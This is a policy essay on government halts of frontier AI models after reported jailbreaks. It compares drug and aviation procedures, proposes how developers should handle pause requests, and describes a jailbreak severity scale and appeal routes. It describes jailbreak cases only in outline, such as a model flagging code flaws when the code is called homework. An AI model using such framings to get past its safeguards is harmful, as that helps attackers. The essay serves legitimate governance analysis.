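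The FDA's rules would have improved the explanation for ending the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the agency must give written reasons when it lifts a hold. Lutnick announced that he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which quotes the announcement, said it was unclear what had changed since 12 June.

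### Differences that weaken the comparison

The FDA and the FAA usually halt something they have already reviewed. A drug trial starts only after the FDA has had 30 days to examine the plan, and every airliner has an approved design. The FAA said the 737-9 inspections were meant to return each aircraft to "the original design which is safe to operate". Fable 5 had no approved version to return to. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But no US law provides for such an approval, and nobody has published what officials agreed to. The lack of an approved version seriously weakens the comparison, because officials who halt a model must decide what counts as safe while customers wait.

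There is also no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and its partners are drafting one that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

Amazon's bypass would score low on gain in ability, since weaker models found the same flaws. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The draft doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other, so Anthropic and Commerce could have used the same scale and still disagreed.

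Governments lack a good measure of jailbreaks, but the FAA has no numerical threshold for "unsafe" either, so this weakens the comparison less than it might seem. The FAA compensates by publicly justifying each finding. Governments have even more reason to explain their decisions fully until they can measure jailbreaks better.

Airlines can park an aircraft and hospitals can return a contaminated batch of a drug, but a developer can't recall published model weights that others have copied. A halt can still stop the developer from offering the model. The procedures for drugs and aircraft therefore carry over reasonably well to closed models like Fable 5, but they carry over to open models only before release. The FDA's 30-day wait before a drug trial begins is the better precedent for open models, because officials can't undo a release if they miss a danger.

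### Differences that call for stronger safeguards

When the FAA grounds an aircraft, airlines can use others that don't have the fault, but an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to another model with the same hacking ability. The halt then does little for security and disrupts customers just as much. Shortly after the June order, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

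A government that halts one model should therefore have to test its main rivals promptly and justify any difference in treatment. It could also write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a control in a temporary export category, so that every developer would know where the threshold lies. That would be closer to an airworthiness directive, which covers every aircraft of the affected design. But equal treatment wouldn't always protect the developer. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at exploiting software flaws, so officials could have had good reason to restrict it alone.

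Secrecy is harder to avoid with AI. The FAA can announce that a bolt may be loose without much risk, but a government that published a working jailbreak would be giving it to attackers. That is a good reason to give the public less detail than the FAA does, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the developer, who has to fix the problem.

The European Commission's procedural rules on fines offer a partial model for handling evidence that can't be made public. They normally let named lawyers and technical experts from outside the company involved see unredacted documents in the Commission's file under strict confidentiality terms. The rules are designed mainly for business secrets and exclude the authorities' own internal documents, so intelligence would need tighter arrangements, such as security clearances. But some independent check is more important when the public can't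 examine the evidence.

When the government issued the order, it was in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain-risk label that followed their contract dispute. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the dispute led some to speculate that the government was targeting the company.

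There is no direct evidence that the dispute influenced Lutnick, and the White House also limited OpenAI's release, though the two had no comparable feud. It also isn't unusual for a government to buy from a company it regulates. The US government buys aircraft from Boeing while the FAA regulates it. The lawsuit and the open hostility are more worrying, because a company that gets no detailed reasons can't rule out a political motive.

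One fairly easy safeguard would be to give the decision to an official with no role in the government's contracts or lawsuits with the developer. Officials well below cabinet level sign clinical holds and airworthiness directives, but a member of the cabinet signed the June order. President Trump's call to ground the 737 MAX in 2019 showed that politics affects aviation too, but the FAA published its order and its reasons, so outsiders could judge whether the evidence supported the decision.

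## What a company should commit to do when a request arrives

A developer can decide in advance how to respond to officials' requests, even though it can't make them follow the FAA's procedures. Anthropic's side says the company had 90 minutes on 12 June to decide whether to withdraw two models. A company that already knows who takes the call, what to ask for and how long it is willing to wait can spend that time reviewing the evidence.

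### Whether to comply at all

A company could comply with every request for a halt, comply only with orders, or comply briefly while the government gives its reasons.

One argument for always complying is that officials may know something the company doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn of a plan to use a model to attack a power grid but be unable to reveal its source. Complying with a mistaken warning would delay the company by a few days, but refusing to act on a correct one could be disastrous. A company is also a poor judge of a product it wants to sell. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

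But a delay is a minor burden only before a release, and even then it may not remove the danger. The policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out that people inside a company could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to adversaries, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). In June, officials were relying at least partly on a report by Amazon, which they could have asked Amazon to share with Anthropic that afternoon, so secret evidence wasn't the main problem. A company that promises to comply every time also lets any official stop any of its products without giving a reason.

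A company that obeys only orders avoids this, because it acts only on decisions that a court can review. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, from a government that had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested releases its own. It also worries that officials could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened, but an informal process would make such abuses hard to detect.

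Anthropic came close to this policy on 12 June, when it didn't agree to withdraw its models on request but obeyed the order within hours. The main drawback is that American officials have no AI statute to use, so when a company refuses a request, they can only do nothing or stretch a law written for something else, as they did with export controls. An order may also be no better reasoned than a request; Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless".

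A company can comply briefly by accepting a short pause, testing the evidence behind the request, and resuming on a fixed date unless the evidence holds up or the government issues an order. This policy assumes that caution is most valuable in the first days, when the company knows least, and that engineers can check most claims quickly. One objection is that pauses get extended, because an official who has obtained three days can ask for three more. OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" but announced no end date. Another objection is that even a baseless request would delay deployment by a few days. A company can reduce both problems by setting the length of the pause in advance and requiring some evidence.

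OpenAI's conduct is the closest real example of brief compliance, although the public never saw the government's reasons. Amodei wants a law to govern such cases. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published days before the June order, compares advanced models to aircraft and proposes mandatory tests by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if the assessment indicated an unacceptable level of one of these risks, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A company could use the same criteria to judge requests now, by asking whether the danger is one of the four and whether anyone independent has assessed it.

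*Leviathan Waking* (2026), by the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, imagines a country with no drug regulator, where a company skips a new voluntary review and its drug puts a few patients in hospital. The government bans the drug indefinitely, and nobody knows whether it wants a remedy for this side effect, a remedy for all side effects, or an apology. Ball's position is harder to classify because he portrays the company as obstinate and the government's reaction as excessive. Ten days later, he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that the administration itself didn't seem to know what standards would satisfy it. If he is right, a company that wants to comply can't tell what it has to do.

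Government officials haven't taken a consistent position, as the contrast between the White House's assurances and Kessler's warning to developers showed.

Complying briefly with a request seems the best policy until legislators write a better one. The company loses only days, and to get a longer delay the government must produce evidence or use a power that a court can review. The company should publish its terms before any dispute, because a time limit announced during one will look like defiance.

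### Receiving and checking a request

A company could publish a contact point for government requests, with someone on duty at all hours who has the authority to start a pause. In June, the treasury secretary instead argued with Anthropic's chief executive by phone. Anthropic is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and could have the team handle government requests too. The staffing costs money. Senior officials will still call the chief executive directly, so the company should state that its deadlines start only when the request reaches the contact point.

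**Written reasons and a legal basis.** The company would ask for a written statement of who is making the request, under what legal authority (if any), what the danger is, what evidence supports it and what measure would be enough. The answers would show whether the company had received a request or an order, and leave a record if the two sides later disagreed. In an account of the June dispute, Ball writes that "it is not clear" how serious the jailbreak was, how specifically the government described it or why Anthropic kept the model up. But preparing a written request takes time in an emergency, and officials may be unable to put secrets in an ordinary letter. The company could comply with a request made by phone for 24 hours, as sponsors must when the FDA imposes a hold by phone, and resume if nothing in writing arrives. Employees with security clearances could read classified evidence.

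**The company should commit to a technical check within hours.** Engineers would reproduce the reported behaviour, try variations and run the same prompts on competing models. This is realistic for many jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Reproducing a known jailbreak should usually be quicker than finding a new one. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run such checks too, through a permanent process, which would give both the company and the government a second opinion.

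The company would need skilled staff on call. A quick check could also give false reassurance. For example, engineers may fail to reproduce a working jailbreak if an official describes it only vaguely. Toner's proposal to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, would help because officials would already know the model when a warning came in.

### Scoring a jailbreak

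A company and a government may both reproduce a jailbreak and still disagree about how serious it is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging severity, and by 3 July it had turned them into a draft scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores.

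| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
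| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because no fix will be ready soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

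Suppose the science ministry calls Harrow, the invented company from the earlier examples, about its model H-4. A researcher has found that H-4 will point out three flaws in an old program if the user calls the code homework. Harrow's engineers give the program to two cheaper models already on the market, and both find the same flaws without being told it is homework. The capability gain is zero, so the finding is CJS-0 even if the trick is widely shared online. Harrow can send the ministry its results the same day and leave H-4 available.

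Now suppose someone posts a prompt on a public forum that makes H-4 write working attacks on many kinds of software at the first attempt. No other model or tool can produce these attacks. This jailbreak would get the highest score on every criterion and reach CJS-4. Harrow should restrict H-4 at once, and withdraw it if its filters can't stop the prompt.

Harrow can't make that last decision from the scale alone. Anthropic promises to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, but a mitigation could be anything from a patch to a withdrawal. Anthropic's example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would surely want the company to act before such attacks began.

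The scale also depends heavily on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for an old flaw, but less so if three companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, because each could cite the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero.

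Secrecy can also lower the score. A technique known only to an intelligence agency gets fewer points because it is hard to discover, even though the agency may have reason to think that a hostile state has found it too. Reviewers could raise the level, but if they all work for the company, they have an obvious interest in not doing so. CAISI or another outside body should score the finding separately, and the company should explain any difference between the two scores.

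CNAS proposes a rival test that also considers "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also through a long conversation or a long task the model does by itself. Anthropic has no separate criterion for depth, which matters more as models do more work unsupervised. Anthropic's scale also covers only hacking, so a warning about biological weapons would need a different scale.

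In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. An industry-wide scale would at least stop each company from choosing a scale that suits it.

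### What happens during the pause

When officials request a pause, Harrow could promise to grant it by default, for up to 72 hours if the model is released and up to 14 days if it isn't. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the limit should be shorter for a released model because customers lose something they already use. The pause would end automatically unless Harrow confirmed a serious danger or received an order. Officials couldn't restart it by resending the same evidence.

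In June, a 72-hour pause starting on Friday afternoon would have lasted until Monday, the day Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials. The government might have accepted that and never sent its letter, though nobody can know. But a competitor could time an alarming report for launch day and cost Harrow three days of sales. Three days may also be too short for a difficult case, since Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. In such a case, Harrow could extend the pause voluntarily, or the government could issue an order and defend it.

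A company shouldn't withdraw a whole model if something milder would remove the danger. CNAS lists increasingly strict steps: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off the public. Anthropic can also adjust how cautious its filters are. If a warning concerned hacking, Harrow could block all security work on H-4 for three days and keep the model available for other work, such as accounting and translation.

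Narrow measures are easier to get wrong. The jailbreak may get past filters, and a patch for one prompt may miss a slightly different version. Some measures also need preparation. To restrict access by identity, a company has to build the checks in advance, as Anthropic found in June, and its customers have to give up some privacy.

**Notice to the board.** The company should tell its board about every request within a day. A chief executive under pressure from a cabinet member might give in to protect a government contract, or refuse out of anger. With this rule, someone else would know what the officials asked for and how the company answered. Waiting for the board to approve the first pause would take too long, but the board should approve any extension. The drawbacks are a greater risk of leaks and some delay if directors are hard to reach.

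**Continuity for critical users.** Hospitals, utilities and security teams may depend on a model that a company has to pause. The company could promise them a warning where possible, a weaker model as a substitute, and continued access to the paused model if that is safe. It should publish the criteria for who keeps access. According to the law firm Steptoe, the list of organisations approved to use GPT-5.6 wasn't public, and others had no way to apply.

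Every exception gives attackers someone to impersonate and gives officials a chance to favour their friends. Exceptions also make sense only when the worry is about who might misuse a model. If H-4 itself behaves dangerously, it is unsafe even when a well-meaning hospital uses it.

### How the pause ends

**Conditions for lifting the delay or pause.** Before the first deadline passes, the company and the government should agree in writing on what result would end the delay or pause. Otherwise, the company could fix the reported problem and then learn that officials want something else. For a jailbreak, they might agree that CAISI will test the new safeguards against the original prompt and variations of it, and that the company can redeploy the model if the safeguards block an agreed share of these prompts. Variations matter because Anthropic's published result for its new classifier covers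 only the technique in Amazon's report.

Even if a condition is precise, a company in a hurry may meet it by blocking large amounts of harmless work, as Anthropic partly did with routine coding. Officials might also use the negotiations to obtain concessions unrelated to the danger. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand control over what models say as a condition of release. The company should therefore agree only to conditions that address the danger in the written request, and negotiate anything else separately.

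**Equal treatment of rivals.** Anthropic wants rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", but no company can promise equal treatment on the government's behalf. A company can ask officials whether they have tested competing models and give them its own comparison. It can also share a jailbreak with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Anthropic already lets researchers who report Fable 5 jailbreaks tell other affected companies, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*.

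A company shouldn't make its first pause conditional on competitors being treated the same way. If H-4 can already help someone attack a hospital, the company shouldn't refuse to pause it because nobody has tested competing models yet. Equal treatment matters more when the government asks for an extension, because by then it has had time to test those models.

### When two governments disagree

Suppose the United States asks Harrow to pause H-4, while an allied government asks it to keep the model running because its own security teams depend on it. If either government has issued an order rather than a request, Harrow must obey it wherever it applies. A European order to withdraw a model from the EU market, for example, leaves the company free to sell it elsewhere. The June order reached further because it required a licence for every destination.

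If both governments have only made requests, Harrow has to decide based on the evidence. Pausing in one country is a reasonable compromise for a local concern, but it does little against hacking, since an attacker can pose as a customer from another country. Harrow should normally start with its short pause, which it can easily reverse, and keep the ally's security teams connected if its check shows this is safe. Unless the law forbids it, Harrow should also tell each government about the other's request so they can negotiate directly.

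Binding demands from two governments could conflict and leave the company with no lawful option. European evaluators can ask for a model's weights, but sending them without a licence could be an offence if the US had imposed a licence requirement like the one in June. The company could apply for the licence at once, show the AI Office the application and ask for more time. Promising to obey both governments wouldn't help, because the company can't resolve the conflict by itself.

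A company also has to decide which governments can trigger its default pause. If any government could, Harrow might have to stop H-4 because a ministry disliked its answers about an election. It would be safer for a company to accept evidence of danger from anyone, but to pause automatically only when the request comes from a government on a published list and concerns a severe risk in the company's safety framework. Governments left off the list may resent it, but they could still send evidence and use their own laws.

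### Requests to release sooner or with fewer safeguards

Officials may also want a model released faster. A government under cyberattack might have good reason to ask Harrow to give H-4 to its defenders before testing is complete, or to remove filters that block their work.

A company should treat a government request to release a model differently from a request to pause, because it can lift a mistaken pause within days but may never be able to undo the effects of a mistaken release. It should refuse by default until the model has passed the tests in its safety framework, and the board should have to approve any exception before the release.

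Harrow could often meet the government's need without lowering its standards for everyone. Like Anthropic with Mythos 5, it could give a vetted group of defenders an early or less restricted version, record how they use it and keep the public release on schedule. If the filters really are too strict, Harrow can loosen them for all customers after checking that they still stop dangerous requests.

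A company that refuses a request may lose contracts or goodwill. A government with the power to block models could also use it to punish a company for refusing to weaken its filters. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its framework for legislation, calls for safeguards against misuse of this power. The company's best protection is probably a dated record of the original request, which would help it show a court or Congress that the government raised the supposed safety concern only after the company refused.

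## Routes of appeal against a halt

A company that believes a halt is wrong can contest the facts, the government's legal power or its motive. Suppose the science ministry orders Harrow, the invented company from the earlier examples, to withdraw H-4 because the model can write working attacks on power stations. Harrow might answer that H-4 can't do this, that no law lets the ministry withdraw a model, or that the minister is punishing Harrow for criticising him. Engineers could settle the factual dispute in days by testing H-4. A judge would have to decide whether the ministry has the legal power. Proof of a motive is usually in officials' messages and memos, which Harrow may see only if it sues.

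American law gives a company under an export order the least help in contesting the facts, even though the June dispute was largely about a factual question, namely how much a jailbreak had unlocked.

### Appealing to the Commerce Department

Under Part 756 of the export regulations, anyone directly harmed by a BIS decision can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The appeal must arrive within 45 days and explain in writing why the decision is wrong. The company can request an informal hearing, which the under secretary may refuse. The under secretary must rule within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons, and that ruling is final. The original order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it.

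An appeal under Part 756 can reopen the facts, so Anthropic could have used it to submit its finding that weaker models produced the same results as Fable 5. But the procedure is poorly suited to a letter from the commerce secretary. The appeal would have gone to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who works for Lutnick and defended the order before Congress. Part 756 covers actions by BIS, and one of the two powers in the letter belongs to the secretary. Mayer Brown describes the other as belonging to BIS, so Anthropic could have argued that the letter was at least partly the bureau's action. Even if Kessler had accepted that argument and ruled for Anthropic, Lutnick could presumably have signed a new letter right away.

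Anthropic could also have applied for a licence, which would have put its evidence before the State, Defense and Energy departments. The regulations give the government 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. The order ended after 18 days, so a company in the same position may do better to negotiate.

### What a court can review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can normally overturn a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts decisions under the export control statute from most of that act, including its rules on court review. A judge therefore can't cancel an export order merely because Commerce misjudged a jailbreak.

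A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the order violates the Constitution, since courts assume that Congress didn't mean to block such claims unless it clearly said so. It can also argue that the official exceeded the powers Congress granted. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Commerce decision on the second ground, even though the export law then in force made the decision final.

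Excess-of-authority claims rarely succeed, however. FedEx brought one against the Commerce Department over export penalties and lost in the same court in 2022, because it had to show an extreme error, not just a misreading of the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

The best-known objection to the June order, that using a model isn't an export, could fail under the strict test because a judge might agree with it but still consider the government's reading arguable. A company would have a stronger case if it could show that the order does something the statute plainly forbids. The order might violate the ban on controlling "informational materials", but only if a court accepted that a model or its answers count as such materials.

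### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that used Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). In its complaint, Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model, which was integral to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute and other laws.

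A customer is in a weaker position than the developer to appeal a halt. Lutnick's order restricted foreign persons, and Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from everyone else. Legion had a more direct complaint over its employees in Canada. It also had little chance of disputing the facts, because Amazon's report wasn't public.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on Legion's claims seems to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order is no longer in force, because a ruling would change nothing. They make an exception when a defendant stops voluntarily but could start again. Legion could point out that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, while the government could reply that it lifted the controls because of Anthropic's promises, not to avoid a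 ruling. If Legion loses that argument, whether Commerce had the power to withdraw the two models will remain undecided until the next order.

### Two rulings on the Pentagon's label

Courts did rule in Anthropic's other dispute with the government. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation limited who could use Claude for military work and left the model on the market. But the government defended it as a national security judgement, as it would defend a halt. The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

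Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The whole rationale was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Before the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models the military was using.

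The remaining claim was that officials couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin compared this claim with the officials' actions. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, his department was still pursuing a contract with the company. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

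Lin also found that the government, having shown no urgency, should have given Anthropic a proper chance to respond before imposing the penalties. Hegseth had given the company three days to accept his terms, but that was not a chance to answer an accusation. MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They did speed up the case, because Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for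 Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The statute in this case allows a company to go straight to the appeals court within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

On 25 September, a U.S. appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

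The judges drew opposite conclusions from the unpredictability of AI models. Lin thought it showed that Anthropic was no more dangerous than its rivals, which made the designation look like punishment. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the government didn't trust was reason enough for caution (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). To prove a bad motive, a company therefore needs evidence of how officials treated its competitors, and the court has to consider that comparison important.

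The government told the appeals court that the California ruling concerned a different statute and a separate decision, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court's full bench to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November.

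The government would surely cite the Washington ruling to defend a future halt. But that ruling concerned what the military uses, where judges have most reason to defer to the government, and withdrawing a model from every customer goes much further. The California ruling would also be hard to repeat, because Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't apply to export orders, and on unusually open hostility from officials. Commerce could claim urgency where the Pentagon couldn't, at least for the first few days after a new jailbreak.

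Both cases took about six months to reach judgment. In practice, whether a company can deploy during that time depends on a judge suspending the halt at the start. Lin temporarily blocked the wider government ban within a month, while the Washington court left the designation it was reviewing in force for the whole case.

### Why a request leaves little to appeal

A company that agrees to an informal request usually has no government decision to challenge. American courts review an agency's final actions, meaning decisions that end its deliberations and have legal consequences. A phone call asking for three more weeks doesn't meet either condition. If the company agrees to wait, the government can say that the delay was the company's own decision.

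Harrow also can't contest the facts if officials never stated any, or their legal authority if they never invoked any. It could still claim coercion, but would face the same obstacles OpenAI would have faced over GPT-5.6.

A written request would improve Harrow's position, because a letter that sets a deadline and mentions consequences begins to look like a reviewable decision. Officials who want to avoid review therefore have a reason to keep making their requests by phone.

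### Prior restraint and *Freedman v. Maryland*

American courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints, which require official permission before someone speaks, than of penalties imposed afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland accepted that the film would have got a licence, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because censors could suppress a film too easily and stopping them took too long.

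The court required three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any ban before the ruling must last only for a short, fixed period. The court must decide promptly. Later rulings also required officials to have clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this law to a system in which companies need approval to release a model or offer access to it. They expect courts to treat this system as a prior restraint if the First Amendment protects models at all. They think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine, but probably does protect text that people use a model to write. They advise legislators to assume strong protection and build in the safeguards from the start.

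This problem has already come up in export licensing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because they set no firm time limit and offered no court review. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling isn't a precedent. The appeal to the under secretary and the exemption from ordinary review still have the weaknesses that the panel criticised.

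There are two good objections to applying *Freedman* to models. Courts waive its safeguards for rules that don't depend on what someone says, such as permits for events in a park, and the government could argue that it is restricting a hacking tool regardless of what it writes. Mark and Scher accept that this distinction is unclear, since testers judge a model largely by its text. Officials can also plausibly say that stopping a cyberattack, unlike restricting a film, is too urgent to wait for a judge.

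*Freedman* partly answers the second objection, because it allows a short ban before the hearing. A similar rule for AI would let the government halt a model immediately for, say, seven days. The halt would then end unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. The June order had no time limit, and Anthropic had to seek its removal.

Legislators could adopt this rule without deciding whether a model is speech. The government would have to prepare its case quickly. Some of the evidence might be secret, but judges already examine classified evidence in private. The main weakness is that few judges could assess a jailbreak without expert help.

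### Drugs, aircraft and the EU

The established systems for drugs and aircraft also keep a halt in force while the company appeals. When a trial's sponsor appeals a clinical hold to a more senior FDA official, the agency aims to answer within 30 days. A sponsor that loses can appeal to the next level, and the trial stays suspended throughout.

For aviation, 49 U.S.C. 46110 lets anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The court can change or cancel the order, and can suspend it for good cause. It must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. This standard favors the agency, but it still requires the FAA to show its evidence, which section 4821 does not require of Commerce.

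In the EU, a provider has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision. European law expressly lets the provider contest the motive, because the grounds for annulment include "misuse of powers", which means using a power for something other than its official purpose. A binding demand to withdraw a model should qualify for review even though the AI Act calls it a request. Judgments often take more than a year. The court's president can suspend a decision much sooner, but the provider must show serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue alone rarely qualifies.

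| Route | What can the company contest? | How fast? | Does the halt continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal within Commerce | Facts and legal power | "A reasonable time" | Yes, unless the under secretary suspends it |
| US court, export order | Clear excess of power, and constitutional claims such as retaliation | Months, or sooner for a temporary ruling | Yes, unless a judge suspends it |
| FDA internal appeal | Mainly the science | About 30 days for each level | Yes |
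| US court, FAA order | Facts, within limits, as well as power and motive | Usually months | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
| EU General Court | Facts, within limits, as well as power and motive | Often more than a year | Yes, unless the court's president suspends it |

None of these routes would reliably have produced a final answer within the 18 days that the June order lasted.

### A fast technical panel

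A quicker appeal could work like a little-used procedure in aviation law. When the FAA revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the revocation is suspended while the full appeal goes ahead, and the board must decide that appeal within 60 days.

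A panel for AI models could follow the same timetable, with the halt remaining in force for the five days. It might have five members with security clearances and experience of testing models, none of them employed by the developer, its competitors or the department that issued the order. The panel would answer only factual questions: whether the jailbreak works, what it enables beyond what other available models can do, and whether a proposed fix stops it. Courts would still decide whether the department had the legal power to order the halt and what its motive was, but they could rely on the panel's independent findings.

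If Anthropic had appealed within the 48 hours, the panel would have had until about 19 June. In that time its members could have tested Fable 5 and several rival models with the prompts from Amazon's report, since most of the work was comparison. They could also have seen any intelligence that the government was unwilling to show Anthropic. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already appoints outside advisers who can receive security clearances, some of them for their technical expertise.

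Five days may be too short to assess a new kind of attack, and a panel that wrongly cleared a dangerous model could do great damage. The panel should therefore be able to extend the halt once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. Suitable members would also be hard to find, because many of the best people work for the developers. Congress would probably have to act to make the panel's findings binding on the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department could set up an advisory panel sooner, and a secretary who overrode its findings would at least have to explain why to Congress.

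Embedded evaluators could review appeals. These are outside testers, such as METR's, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They already know the model and its safeguards, so they could start within hours. But they depend on the developer for that access and might lose future work if their findings are harsh. If they approved the safeguards that the government now says have failed, they would be reviewing their own judgement. An evaluator embedded at one company might also hold confidential information about a competitor.

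Embedded evaluators would serve better as witnesses than as members of an appeal panel. An evaluator could show the panel how to reproduce a result, hand over earlier test records and point out what the developer had left out. Members with no ties to the company would make the finding. The evaluator's contract would have to let it speak to the panel without the developer's permission. An evaluator could still sit on the panel in a case about a company it has never worked for, if it disclosed its other clients.

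## What should be made public, by whom and when

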